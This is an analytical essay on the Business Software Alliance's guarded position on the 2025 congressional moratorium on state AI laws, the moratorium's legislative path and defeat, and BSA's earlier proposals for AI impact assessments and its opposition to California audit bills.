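# The Business Software Alliance's position on the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

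## The moratorium and the trade group

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause, generally known as the moratorium, that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The Senate rewrote the clause in June, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. While the Senate was still debating the clause, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the trade group of the enterprise software industry, issued a statement that explained the clause's purpose and called for national AI standards, but did not explicitly say whether Congress should pass it. BSA had earlier urged Congress to regulate AI. Whether those positions are consistent depends largely on what the moratorium would have done.

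### Preemption by way of the budget

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Usually, Congress writes a national rule and bars the states from contradicting it, or sometimes from adding to it. The moratorium barred state rules without setting a national one. Hung (2026), a law-journal article on the clause, distinguishes a statute that displaces conflicting regulation from one that threatens "to erase the space for any local voice".

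The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget bill to avoid a Senate filibuster. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past one, and Republicans had 53 in 2025. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* explains that a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority.

The Byrd Rule keeps non-budget policy out of budget reconciliation bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, a provision fails the rule's test if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its effect on them is "merely incidental" to some other policy goal. Any senator can object, the Senate's parliamentarian advises on the objection, and overturning a ruling against the provision takes 60 votes. The Republicans would have needed seven Democrats, and House Democrats had opposed the moratorium as a bloc. The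 clause therefore had to look like a budget measure, which explains most of its odder features.

### What the House passed

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the moratorium there. On May 14 the committee advanced it by 29 votes to 24, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove it. (The 30–24 vote in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) was on the committee's whole budget bill.) The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. AI was a very small part of the bill. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the section was 450 words long and quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, saying afterwards that she would have voted no had she known the section was there.

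Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* first gives the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI, then sets out the moratorium. The funding was the moratorium's budget justification. Guthrie argued that state AI laws could jeopardize the investment. It's hard to see how a Colorado law on hiring software would interfere with the Commerce Department's upgrades, and the drafters later switched to a different mechanism, which suggests that they also expected trouble with the argument.

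The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would not have been repealed, but no state could have enforced them until 2035.

According to a Stanford count reported by The Markup, 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, and in California alone the moratorium threatened 20 laws in force and 30 pending bills. The third item on the list, "automated decision systems", broadened the moratorium's scope. The House defined these as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace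 human decision making". A credit score fits that description, and so does much software that is not usually called AI. Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator who wrote his state's privacy law, told the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, that the law's rules on profiling consumers would probably fall even though they never mention "artificial intelligence". In the same article, Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, said he thought state privacy laws would survive, a disagreement that courts would have had to settle.

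The exceptions were narrower than they first appear. One exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. The House added it after the committee stage, along with the reference to interstate commerce, and a committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the aim was to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. A state could therefore have kept prosecuting people under a criminal deepfake law. But the exception did not cover Washington State's law on election deepfakes, which lets a wronged candidate sue. A Senate Commerce Committee document cites that law as an example of one the moratorium would have made unenforceable.

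The other exception had three conditions. The law had to have the "primary purpose and effect" of facilitating AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law imposed it in the same way on comparable non-AI systems. And any fee had to be reasonable and the same for AI as for everything else. The House text joins these conditions with "and", so, read literally, it required a law to meet all three. A general anti-discrimination law would then fail the first, because its purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. Summaries at the time tended to present the conditions as separate exceptions, which would have left ordinary consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes safe.

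Defenders of the moratorium answered that such a law doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exception. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that states would stay free to use consumer-protection laws that do not target AI specifically. Judges might well have read the moratorium that way. Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado assistant attorney general, suggested to the IAPP that a state could bring an unfair-practices case over the same conduct and leave out the words "automated decision making". Still, that is an uncomfortable basis for enforcing a statute, and the Senate later changed the wording.

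Neither the House text nor any Senate version replaced the state laws with federal AI rules. None set a safety standard, required companies to make disclosures or assess the risks of their systems, or required Congress to write such rules by a set date. Supporters said Congress would use the time to act. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the country's first broad state AI act in 2024, backed a moratorium of two to four years because it would "give Congress a chance to figure this out". If Congress did nothing, companies would have had a decade with neither state nor federal AI rules, apart from whatever general law still applied to them.

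### The Senate's broadband condition

The House version was an easy target under the Byrd Rule because it was only an order to the states and moved no federal money. On June 5, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, published a version that worked through a grant program instead. He did this to satisfy the rule, according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog. Unlike a prohibition, a condition on who may receive federal funds is a budget provision.

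The program was Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access in poorly served areas through grants to 56 states and territories. Cruz added $500 million to it, widened it to cover AI infrastructure, and made compliance with the ten-year moratorium a condition of funding. As Cruz described it, this was no longer strictly preemption, because a state that turned down the money could keep enforcing its laws.

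The main dispute in June was how much money a state would give up by refusing the moratorium. The June 5 text, reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), withheld all "amounts made available to carry out this section" from a state that did not comply, and the section covered the whole broadband program. The ban was in a separate subsection that did not mention accepting funds. The Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* concluded that the ban bound every state, whether or not the state accepted funds. The wording supports that reading, whatever Cruz intended. His draft also omitted the House's exception for criminal penalties.

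Cruz revised the text later in the month, and the moratorium became a "temporary pause". BSA also uses the word "pause". The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, calls the arrangement voluntary, saying a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws "if - and only if" it chose to take a share of the new $500 million. By that account, a state that refused would have given up only a small sum, less than $9 million if the new money were split evenly among 56 recipients.

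Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought this was wrong and explained why in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The government had already promised the $42.45 billion to the states, but no state had yet committed its share to the companies that would lay the cables. As she read the revised text, a state could not do so until it certified that it was complying with the moratorium, and the agency in charge gained a new power to take back money from states that did not. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in broadband money waiting and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is talking to an AI. Utah would have had to choose between the money and the law, even if it never applied for the new fund.

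The parliamentarian had cleared the pause once. Then, according to a Bloomberg report that the Center for American Progress relayed, she told Cruz that the revised pause might break the rules and that he should rewrite it. He did, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* announced that she had cleared it again.

### The compromise and the vote

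The moratorium still lacked a majority after it passed the Byrd Rule. Senators of both parties objected to it, as did 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Among the most persistent objectors was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians' voices and likenesses from AI imitation. She and Cruz reached a deal at the end of June.

The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* cut the moratorium to five years and tied the condition expressly to the new $500 million. That answered most of Cantwell's objection. But the clause on taking money back covers "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepts new money and then fails to comply, and it doesn't limit those funds to the new money. A state that took its $9 million and later enforced an AI law seems to have risked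 its older broadband grant as well.

The exceptions grew. An "or" replaced the troublesome "and", so a general law no longer had to be intended to promote AI to qualify. The text also listed kinds of law that could continue, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But these laws could apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase the text did not define. A child-safety law that put real demands on a chatbot company would presumably have been challenged in court over whether the demands were undue. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned that this would bring a flood of litigation and a different kind of patchwork, created by judges' differing rulings.

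The deal lasted less than a day. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Blackburn said in a floor speech, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and listed AI and privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass while the states passed theirs. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment whose filed text has one instruction, "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m., with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The rest of the budget bill became law on July 4.

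The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, and it seems unlikely that all 99 senators who did so had come to oppose it on the merits overnight. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision was going to fail, and its supporters had little reason to vote for it. The tally does show that almost no senator was willing to defend a moratorium with no federal rules attached once it was going to lose.

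### Who BSA speaks for

Enterprise software is software that organizations buy for their own operations, such as payroll and personnel systems, databases, design tools, security monitoring and customer-service desks. BSA represents the companies that make it. In September 2023, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, testified to a Senate subcommittee and attached a list of examples involving AI (*Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, 2023). The pharmacy chain Walgreens uses a platform from Databricks to forecast demand for medicines across nearly 9,000 stores. Zendesk's software analyzes a customer's message to identify the request and sends it to the right agent. Workday's software recommends training courses to employees.

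Espinel's testimony distinguishes developers, which design or produce an AI system, from deployers, which use one, such as a bank deciding on loans. A BSA member is typically a developer when it sells to the bank. It may also be a deployer when it uses AI in its own hiring or customer support, and some members build their products on models that another company trained. Their customers are deployers almost by definition. BSA therefore has reason to care how a law divides duties between the two roles, because its members can have either role and need to keep their customers happy.

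BSA's membership has shifted toward companies that train AI models. Espinel's testimony lists 39 members. The letter that BSA (2026) sent to Cruz and Cantwell in July 2026 lists 44, and about thirty companies appear on both lists, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Adobe and Cisco. The additions include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models; and EY, an accounting and consulting firm. Google, Meta and Amazon appear on neither list. BSA is therefore not very representative of "Big Tech", at least if the phrase means search, social media and online retail.

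Its members had an interest in the moratorium because laws on hiring, lending or insurance software apply directly to products that some of them sell. A company that sells one personnel system to employers in every state would rather build it to one set of rules than to fifty. Espinel also told the senators that businesses "will only adopt AI-powered products and services that they trust", and argued that legislation would help to create that trust. A software seller can want a national law both for uniform rules and for customers' trust, but the moratorium would have dealt with only the first.

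Individual members could be blunter than their trade group. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft, which is a BSA member, and Meta, which is not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in May 2025 that it was difficult to comply with "50 different sets of regulations". It would be a mistake to read OpenAI's views into BSA's June 2025 statement, because the two membership lists date from almost two years before it and a year after, and leave open whether OpenAI had joined by then.

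## What BSA said about the moratorium

BSA (2025) published its statement on June 26, a day before Senate leaders expected to start voting on the budget bill. The four-sentence statement is from Craig Albright, the senior vice president who runs BSA's lobbying of Congress, the administration and the states.

### Albright's four sentences

Albright began by saying that the proposed pause "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" in which states pass "conflicting and unworkable laws" that hold back innovation and burden both the companies that develop AI and those that adopt it. This wording describes the pause's aim but leaves open whether it would have worked or been worthwhile. It also describes a possible future, so Albright was not claiming that state laws already conflicted.

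Albright's next two sentences don't mention the states. He argued that a country's competitiveness in AI depends on "widespread adoption across the economy" as well as on cutting-edge technology, and that the economies that adopt AI successfully are best placed to compete. Many Republicans who wanted light regulation talked instead about building better models than China. Albright's argument suits software sellers, but it doesn't settle much about the moratorium, because adoption depends on customers' trust as well as on uniform rules.

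Only the last sentence states a BSA position. "BSA supports clear and consistent national standards," Albright said, meaning standards that strengthen AI security, build public trust and give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. The moratorium contained no standards. A senator could have taken the sentence as a reason to vote for the pause, because it might clear the way for national standards, or as polite criticism of Congress for offering a pause instead.

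Albright did not ask the Senate to pass, amend or remove the provision. He also did not comment on its ten-year length, its exceptions or its use of broadband money, although BSA's press office mentioned the broadband condition when introducing his remarks. Most importantly, he did not say whether states should keep enforcing their laws until national standards exist. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal later sank the provision, had told Axios (2025) that she did not want to block the states "until we have a national standard in place". The same newsletter reported that many others in Congress shared Ted Cruz's preference for a federal standard over assorted state laws. Supporting national standards therefore committed BSA to very little, because the dispute was over what should happen in the meantime.

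### Sympathy or distance

BSA may have liked the moratorium without endorsing it, or it may have deliberately withheld support because it wanted a federal AI law rather than a pause on state laws.

Albright's wording suggests sympathy for the moratorium. He explained the provision as its supporters did and repeated none of the objections being raised at the time, such as states' rights and consumer protection. He had also been writing about a "pause" and a "so-called 'moratorium'" since May 27, before Cruz's text adopted the softer name "temporary pause" on June 23, according to Axios (2025).

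That earlier piece, BSA's *What to Watch on Tech in Congress' Tax Bill* (2025), is also the best evidence that BSA withheld its endorsement deliberately, because Albright openly supported two other provisions of the House text in it. He said BSA had urged Congress to restore the tax deduction for research and development (R&D) in full and "will continue to advocate for this priority", and he called the $500 million for federal computer systems "a welcome step". He did not advocate for the provision on state AI laws. He put a question mark in the heading, called the provision "closely observed", noted its procedural obstacles in the Senate and gave the same worst-case explanation that he would use in June. He added that, whatever happened to the provision, the bill had "elevated the idea" of a pause.

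BSA kept to this pattern after the Senate vote. When the House sent the final bill to President Trump on July 3, Albright told the trade publication *Inside AI Policy* that BSA "applauds members of Congress" for the R&D deduction. The passage that BSA (2025) reposted doesn't mention the moratorium, which the Senate had removed two days earlier. BSA seems to have published no separate statement on the vote.

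Accounts of BSA's lobbying on the bill are also about the deduction. Tech Oversight Project's *Trump's Tax Bill Gave Huge Handouts to Big Tech* (2025), a report by critics of the industry, names BSA among the groups that lobbied for it. No press report has turned up that says BSA lobbied for or against the moratorium, but this is weak evidence that it didn't, since trade groups do much of their lobbying in private. Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes, Big Tech's lobbying* blames "Big Tech" for pushing the moratorium and counts Microsoft and OpenAI in that group. Both appear on the member list that BSA gave the Senate on July 30, so OpenAI joined BSA either before Albright's statement or within five weeks after it.

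Other trade groups readily endorsed the moratorium. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told House Speaker Mike Johnson on May 20 that it "enthusiastically supports" the moratorium, and urged Congress "to act decisively". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave milder but still clear support. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in a May 13 statement, while the proposal was still in committee, that "CCIA is encouraged by the proposed moratorium" (CCIA, 2025).

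The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) organized a coalition letter on June 9 to tell Senate leaders that the signatories "strongly support" the ten-year moratorium. BSA did not sign the letter, but this is weak evidence of its position. Apart from the Chamber, the national signatories were associations of career colleges, independent oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and makers of food equipment, and nearly all the rest were state and local chambers of commerce. CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association didn't sign either, although both had already endorsed the moratorium on their own.

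BSA has not explained its reticence, but some reasons are plausible. Albright's team also lobbies state governments, and publicly asking Congress to suspend their laws would have hurt his standing with them. BSA had also spent years asking Congress for AI rules, so campaigning for a bill that contained none would have been awkward. And in May Albright already thought the provision might not survive the Senate, in which case endorsing it would have had drawbacks and no benefit.

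BSA said a little more in July, after the moratorium had failed and while Cruz was telling reporters that it would "absolutely" come back. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* quotes Aaron Cooper, BSA's senior vice president for global policy, who said that a "patchwork of 50 different state laws" would make it much harder for adopters to use AI and leave them less competitive. He said that "we all want" "a good framework at the federal level", but he did not back a second attempt at the moratorium. BSA (2025) reposted the remarks on July 16 and wrote in the headline that Cooper "Calls for Federal AI Framework".

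The evidence suggests that BSA shared the moratorium's aim but chose not to endorse the moratorium itself. There is no sign that BSA opposed the provision, which it never criticized in these remarks.

### How much of a patchwork there was

Albright's worst case was a prediction about state legislatures that can be roughly checked. Supporters of the moratorium usually cited the number of bills introduced. The Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association both put it at more than 1,000 for 2025, and MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) gives 1,064. But most bills don't become law. By late May, 26 states had enacted just over 75 AI measures that year, about 7 percent of MultiState's total, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Axios (2025). The two organizations may define an AI bill differently, and some legislatures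 were still in session, so the true share could be somewhat different, but the measures enacted by then were still a small fraction of the number in the letters.

BSA's own figures on privacy law show a similar gap. Kate Goodloe, a BSA managing director, testified on July 30 to a Senate subcommittee that Blackburn chairs. The yearly figures in her testimony, *Protecting the Virtual You* (Goodloe, 2025), add up to at least 374 comprehensive privacy bills introduced by state legislators from 2019 to 2025. States enacted 19 such laws in that period, or about one for every twenty bills. California had passed its own law in 2018. The 19 later laws all use the same basic structure, and Goodloe called the result "remarkably consistent".

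She also repeated Albright's phrase, saying that a federal privacy law would guard against "a worst-case scenario" in which 50 states impose conflicting obligations. But seven years after the first state privacy law, BSA's own witness said, "We are not yet in that scenario". She did see signs of trouble, as seven states had amended their privacy laws that year and California's privacy agency had just approved 119 pages of new rules, some of them on automated decisions. The privacy record is still a reason to doubt that 50 legislatures left alone will produce 50 incompatible regimes, though AI law may turn out less orderly because it covers subjects as different as deepfakes and driverless cars.

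In the spring of 2025 the states were, if anything, retreating from the kind of AI law that matters most to BSA's members. Colorado's 2024 act, the model for many other bills, regulates AI that makes consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reports that similar bills failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill against algorithmic discrimination, and the sponsor of Connecticut's bill removed its discrimination rules. Colorado's legislators tried and failed to narrow their act before it took effect.

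Explaining the retreat to Pluribus, Albright said that opponents of regulation "have been emboldened after the last election" and that officials worried moving too fast would hurt their states economically. These remarks are somewhat at odds with his statement five weeks later, because a ten-year pause had less to prevent if state officials were already holding back for fear of economic damage. BSA reposted the remarks on May 19 as *Increased Wave in State AI Legislation* (2025). The title fits a prediction Albright made six months earlier, and the number of bills did rise, but his new point was that the politics had turned against regulation.

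The number of laws is also a poor guide to the burden on any one company. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from deepfake bans to rules for autonomous vehicles. A company that sells payroll software could ignore most laws like these.

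State laws can differ without conflicting. Strictly speaking, two laws conflict if a company can't obey both. Otherwise, the company can build its product to meet the stricter law and sell it everywhere. The Chamber complained about this in its letter, arguing that products would be limited even in states that pass no AI laws, because companies want one national product that complies with the other states' rules. One can fairly object to California's legislature deciding what Texans can buy, but a company in that position faces one demanding standard, which is a different problem from the "conflicting and unworkable" laws in Albright's statement.

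The industry offered little evidence on what compliance costs. The Consumer Technology Association warned of "crushing compliance burdens" but gave no figure. The Chamber cited its own 2024 report, in which 25 percent of small-business owners said they were not using AI tools because of "legal or compliance issues", a category broad enough to include worries about federal law. A majority also feared that other states' laws would raise their compliance and litigation costs, but that was an expectation, not a record of what they had paid. Hilary Wandall, the chief compliance officer of the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet, told S&P Global (2025) that too many different laws put "too much work in the system". She is probably right, and small firms without legal departments probably feel it most. Claims about how large the cost is, and whether it exceeds the harm the laws prevent, remained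 assertions.

The prediction that states would regulate more has held up better. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, announced a survey of state AI legislation that found bipartisan interest. More state regulation makes conflicts more likely, but doesn't show that any have happened.

### The gap a pause would have left

Many opponents of the moratorium accepted that fifty sets of rules were worse than one good set. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who advises the Center for AI Safety, said so to S&P Global but added, "It's just that's not what the moratorium was offering". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the same objection in an op-ed that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. He thought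 AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so ten years was far too long to wait. Without a plan for federal action, he wrote, there would be "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He objected even though the moratorium would have spared Anthropic the same state laws as its competitors.

The Consumer Technology Association told Johnson that the moratorium "does not mean abdicating oversight", because existing consumer-protection and civil-rights law would deal with harms while Congress developed a risk-based framework. According to The Dispatch, industry lobbyists also pointed out that a moratorium would not stop the federal government from regulating. That is true, but the provision would not have required Congress to act. The Chamber wrote in its letter that Congress would have time to consider AI rules and adopt them "as necessary", so it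 did not assume that Congress would act.

The moratorium might also have made BSA's "clear and consistent national standards" less likely. Companies press Congress for a national standard largely because they dislike complying with state ones, and they would have had much less reason to do so if the state laws had been unenforceable until 2035.

Congress was not close to writing such standards. The Dispatch found that only one of that year's AI bills had got through committee, and none was a comprehensive framework. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, saw little Republican interest in "any guardrails". His Republican counterpart, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, didn't think a framework would take long to develop, and he thought the fight over the moratorium had given Congress a reason to start.

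BSA's Goodloe testified that a federal privacy law should be "worthy of preemption", by which she meant that it should replace state laws without weakening their protections and let state attorneys general enforce it. The moratorium would have failed that test because it suspended the states' AI protections without replacing them, but Albright did not apply any such test to it in June.

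## The federal law BSA had asked for

Less than two years before the moratorium vote, BSA had asked Congress for a fairly specific law. In September 2023 Espinel told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that best-practice documents, including BSA's own, "are not enough, and legislation is needed", and she urged Congress not to wait. (The subcommittee's senior Republican was Marsha Blackburn, who later helped to remove the moratorium.) Espinel wanted Congress to require companies that develop or use AI in high-risk ways to set up a risk management program, assess each high-risk use every year, and certify publicly that they had done both.

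Under Espinel's proposal, a use of AI was high-risk if the AI determined whether a person was eligible for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, or could enter a place open to the public. Software that predicts which fonts a document needs would face no new duties. None of the BSA members' products that Espinel described in the annex to her testimony appears to meet the definition, although some members sell hiring software, which could.

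The risk management program is a company's standing procedure, which sets out who is responsible for an AI system's risks and when compliance staff review the engineers' work. Espinel suggested building it on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had published that year. The impact assessment applies the procedure to one system. According to BSA's August 2023 paper *Impact Assessments*, the assessment's purposes are to identify the risks, estimate how much harm they could do, and document what the company did to reduce them.

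### How a bank's loan software would be assessed

BSA's *AI Developers and Deployers*, published in March 2023, uses the example of a bank that buys a system to sort loan applications. The software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Each writes its own assessment, and BSA listed what each should document:

| The software company | The bank |
|---|---|
| The system's intended purpose | The purpose for which the bank intends to use it |
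| Its known limitations | Transparency measures, including notices to applicants |
| Known, likely and specific high risks, and steps taken to reduce them | Known, likely and specific high risks, and steps taken to reduce them |
| An overview of the training data | A summary of how the bank evaluates the system, if applicable |
| A summary of its evaluation before sale | Monitoring after launch and safeguards for users, if applicable |

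Suppose the software learned from old loan decisions in which lenders had turned down too many sound applicants from certain neighborhoods. The software company has the data, so it is the one that can spot this. It would record the risk, perhaps stop the system from using addresses, test it again and write up the result. The bank would then do its own assessment, using information the software company generally can't see, such as whether a loan officer reviews refusals and what applicants complain about. If the bank later expands into a region unlike the one in the data, the system may become less accurate. Espinel called this "drift", and it is a good reason to repeat the assessment every year.

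Her own example of a design flaw was an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed urgent care. It predicted patients' needs from past spending. Because Black patients historically had less access to care, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than similarly sick white patients. A developer that had to justify using spending as a stand-in for sickness might have caught the flaw before selling the product.

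It makes sense to divide the work this way, but BSA's lists leave gaps. Bias in a loan system may be obvious only to someone who compares the training data with the refusals, and neither list includes an exchange of records between the two companies. BSA also attaches "if applicable" to the bank's evaluation and monitoring, the two items most likely to reveal unfair refusals. Espinel said companies should have to act on the risks they find, but she didn't specify in her testimony how much risk would be too much.

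Applicants would not see any of this. In June 2023, BSA argued in its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* that assessments should stay confidential, because companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish the assessments. Regulators could ask for an assessment during an investigation, but the public would get only the company's statement that it had done one. BSA wrote in June that companies "may want to" certify that they had done assessments, and by September Espinel was asking Congress to require it.

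### From voluntary framework to legislative agenda

The request grew out of *Confronting Bias*, a voluntary framework that BSA published in June 2021 after a year's work with its members. It told companies how to assess an AI system for unintended bias at each stage of its life. The law that Espinel proposed kept the framework's emphasis on discrimination. It would not have covered election deepfakes, for example, so it would have replaced only some of the state laws that the moratorium threatened.

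Nine days after Espinel testified, three Democrats introduced a bill built around the same idea, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Craig Albright said in a statement from BSA (2023) that requiring impact assessments for high-risk AI "is the right overall approach", but that BSA had concerns about how workable the bill would be. He stressed that rules should reflect the separate roles of developers and deployers, but did not say which provisions failed to do this. BSA did not endorse the bill, even though it contained BSA's main request.

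BSA kept asking for a federal law in 2024. According to Axios, its agenda that year called on Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses, and its staff had been meeting members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Those two committees produced the moratorium a year later. Albright promised that BSA would be "a loud voice calling for meaningful legislation".

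The request is much less visible in 2025. When BSA (2025) announced that year's agenda on January 22, two days after President Trump took office, it called for "strong and clear laws for consumer privacy and AI" and for "one set of national rules". The announcement did not mention impact assessments, high-risk uses or bias. The call for AI laws appeared under harmonizing technology laws, and a separate item on developing American AI covered research, infrastructure and technical standards. BSA had stopped advertising the request to Congress, which Republicans now controlled, though the idea may still have been in the agenda itself, since the announcement was only a summary.

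BSA still supported impact assessments. In February 2025 its head of state advocacy, Heather Curry, called them "critical tools to mitigate the risk of bias", according to Inside AI Policy's *BSA Supports AI Impact Risk Assessments, Raises Concerns About Broad Scope* (2025). She was responding to a California AI bill, which she criticized as too broad. In August, a month after the moratorium failed, BSA (2025) repeated its "longstanding call" for a federal AI law in a blog post that recommended "risk-based AI governance". That phrase could cover Espinel's proposal or something much weaker.

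### Colorado, California and the dispute over audits

While Congress did nothing, Colorado passed a law much like the one Espinel had described. In September 2024 BSA gave a presentation to the task force reviewing the state's new AI act. BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024) lists five features of the act that BSA "appreciates": it focused on high-risk uses, distinguished developers from deployers, required impact assessments, required risk management programs, and left enforcement to the attorney general alone. BSA liked this basic design but asked for clarifying changes. It worried that the definitions would cover companies that don't develop high-risk AI, and that the rules on reporting incidents were written as if developers stay in touch with their customers after a sale.

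California's AB 1018, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went further. It required developers to regularly evaluate their systems' performance and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*, to hire an independent auditor to assess their compliance. In a letter of August 11, *Assembly Bill 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), BSA opposed the bill unless it was amended, and asked for risk management programs and impact assessments, "Not Third-Party Audits". BSA also wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, whereas the bill allowed consumers to sue under existing laws and gave enforcement powers to several state and local agencies.

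The definitions BSA offered instead were narrow. A system would be high-risk only if someone designed or substantially modified it "with the intended purpose of making consequential decisions", so an employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could argue that the law didn't apply. BSA seems to have offered the same wording around the country. The definition of a deployer it proposed in a letter to California refers to companies doing business "in the Commonwealth", a term California doesn't use for itself.

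The case for an outside check is that a company assessing its own product has a financial interest in finding it acceptable, and under BSA's proposal nobody outside the company would normally read the assessment. A regulator could ask for it during an investigation, but would need a reason to open one, and an applicant who was refused a loan might never learn enough to complain. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a companion bill on AI auditors, describes third-party audits as a way to build public trust in AI, which was also Espinel's reason for wanting a law.

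Supporters of AB 1018 emphasized testing before use. The *AB 1018 Letter of Support* (2025) from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, cites healthcare software that underestimated the needs of Black patients, apparently the same case that Espinel gave the Senate. The case is awkward for internal assessment because a research team's study exposed the problem. An internal assessment might have found it too, but a company could have taken the same figures as an accurate forecast of costs.

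BSA had a serious answer, which was that AI auditing had few agreed standards and no professional body to certify auditors. Two audits of one system could therefore measure different things. A company could also shop for a lenient auditor. An auditor may need access to trade secrets, consumers' personal data or the system itself, which creates privacy and security risks that an internal review avoids.

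The point about standards is the strongest of these, but most of it also applies to self-assessment. A company that would choose a lenient auditor would presumably be lenient with itself. In its June 2023 comments, BSA quoted a report, co-published by its member Workday, that praised impact assessments because "they do not rely on technical standards". If audits are unreliable without standards, it's hard to see why assessments would be practical without them, unless the aim is only to improve a company's internal habits and not to assure anyone else. BSA did say that this was the "principal value" of assessments. On confidentiality, BSA notes in its comments that its members' customers often demand security certifications, so companies already have some experience giving outsiders access.

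Bauer-Kahan's other bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state, which might have started to fix the lack of oversight that BSA complained about. BSA opposed this bill too, three days after its letter on AB 1018. In *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), BSA argued that standards should come from international bodies, one of which had already published more than 20 on AI, and that California would undercut them by writing its own. This worry is reasonable for companies that sell worldwide, but BSA's argument set no date by which it would accept mandatory audits.

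AB 1018 stalled in September 2025. Fox-Sowell (2025) reported in *BSA Releases Statement on AB 1018 Pause* that BSA had "led an opposition campaign" against the bill.

### Colorado replaces its act

After an attempt to narrow Colorado's act failed in the spring of 2025, a special session only postponed it to June 2026 (Mondaq, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*). In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 1 legislators introduced a replacement, SB26-189.

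According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the new bill moved away from risk management and impact assessments and toward disclosure and consumer rights. The bank would have to tell applicants that it uses the software and explain the software's role in the decision to anyone it turned down. Those applicants could then ask to correct wrong data. These requirements would replace an assessment that applicants never see as their main protection.

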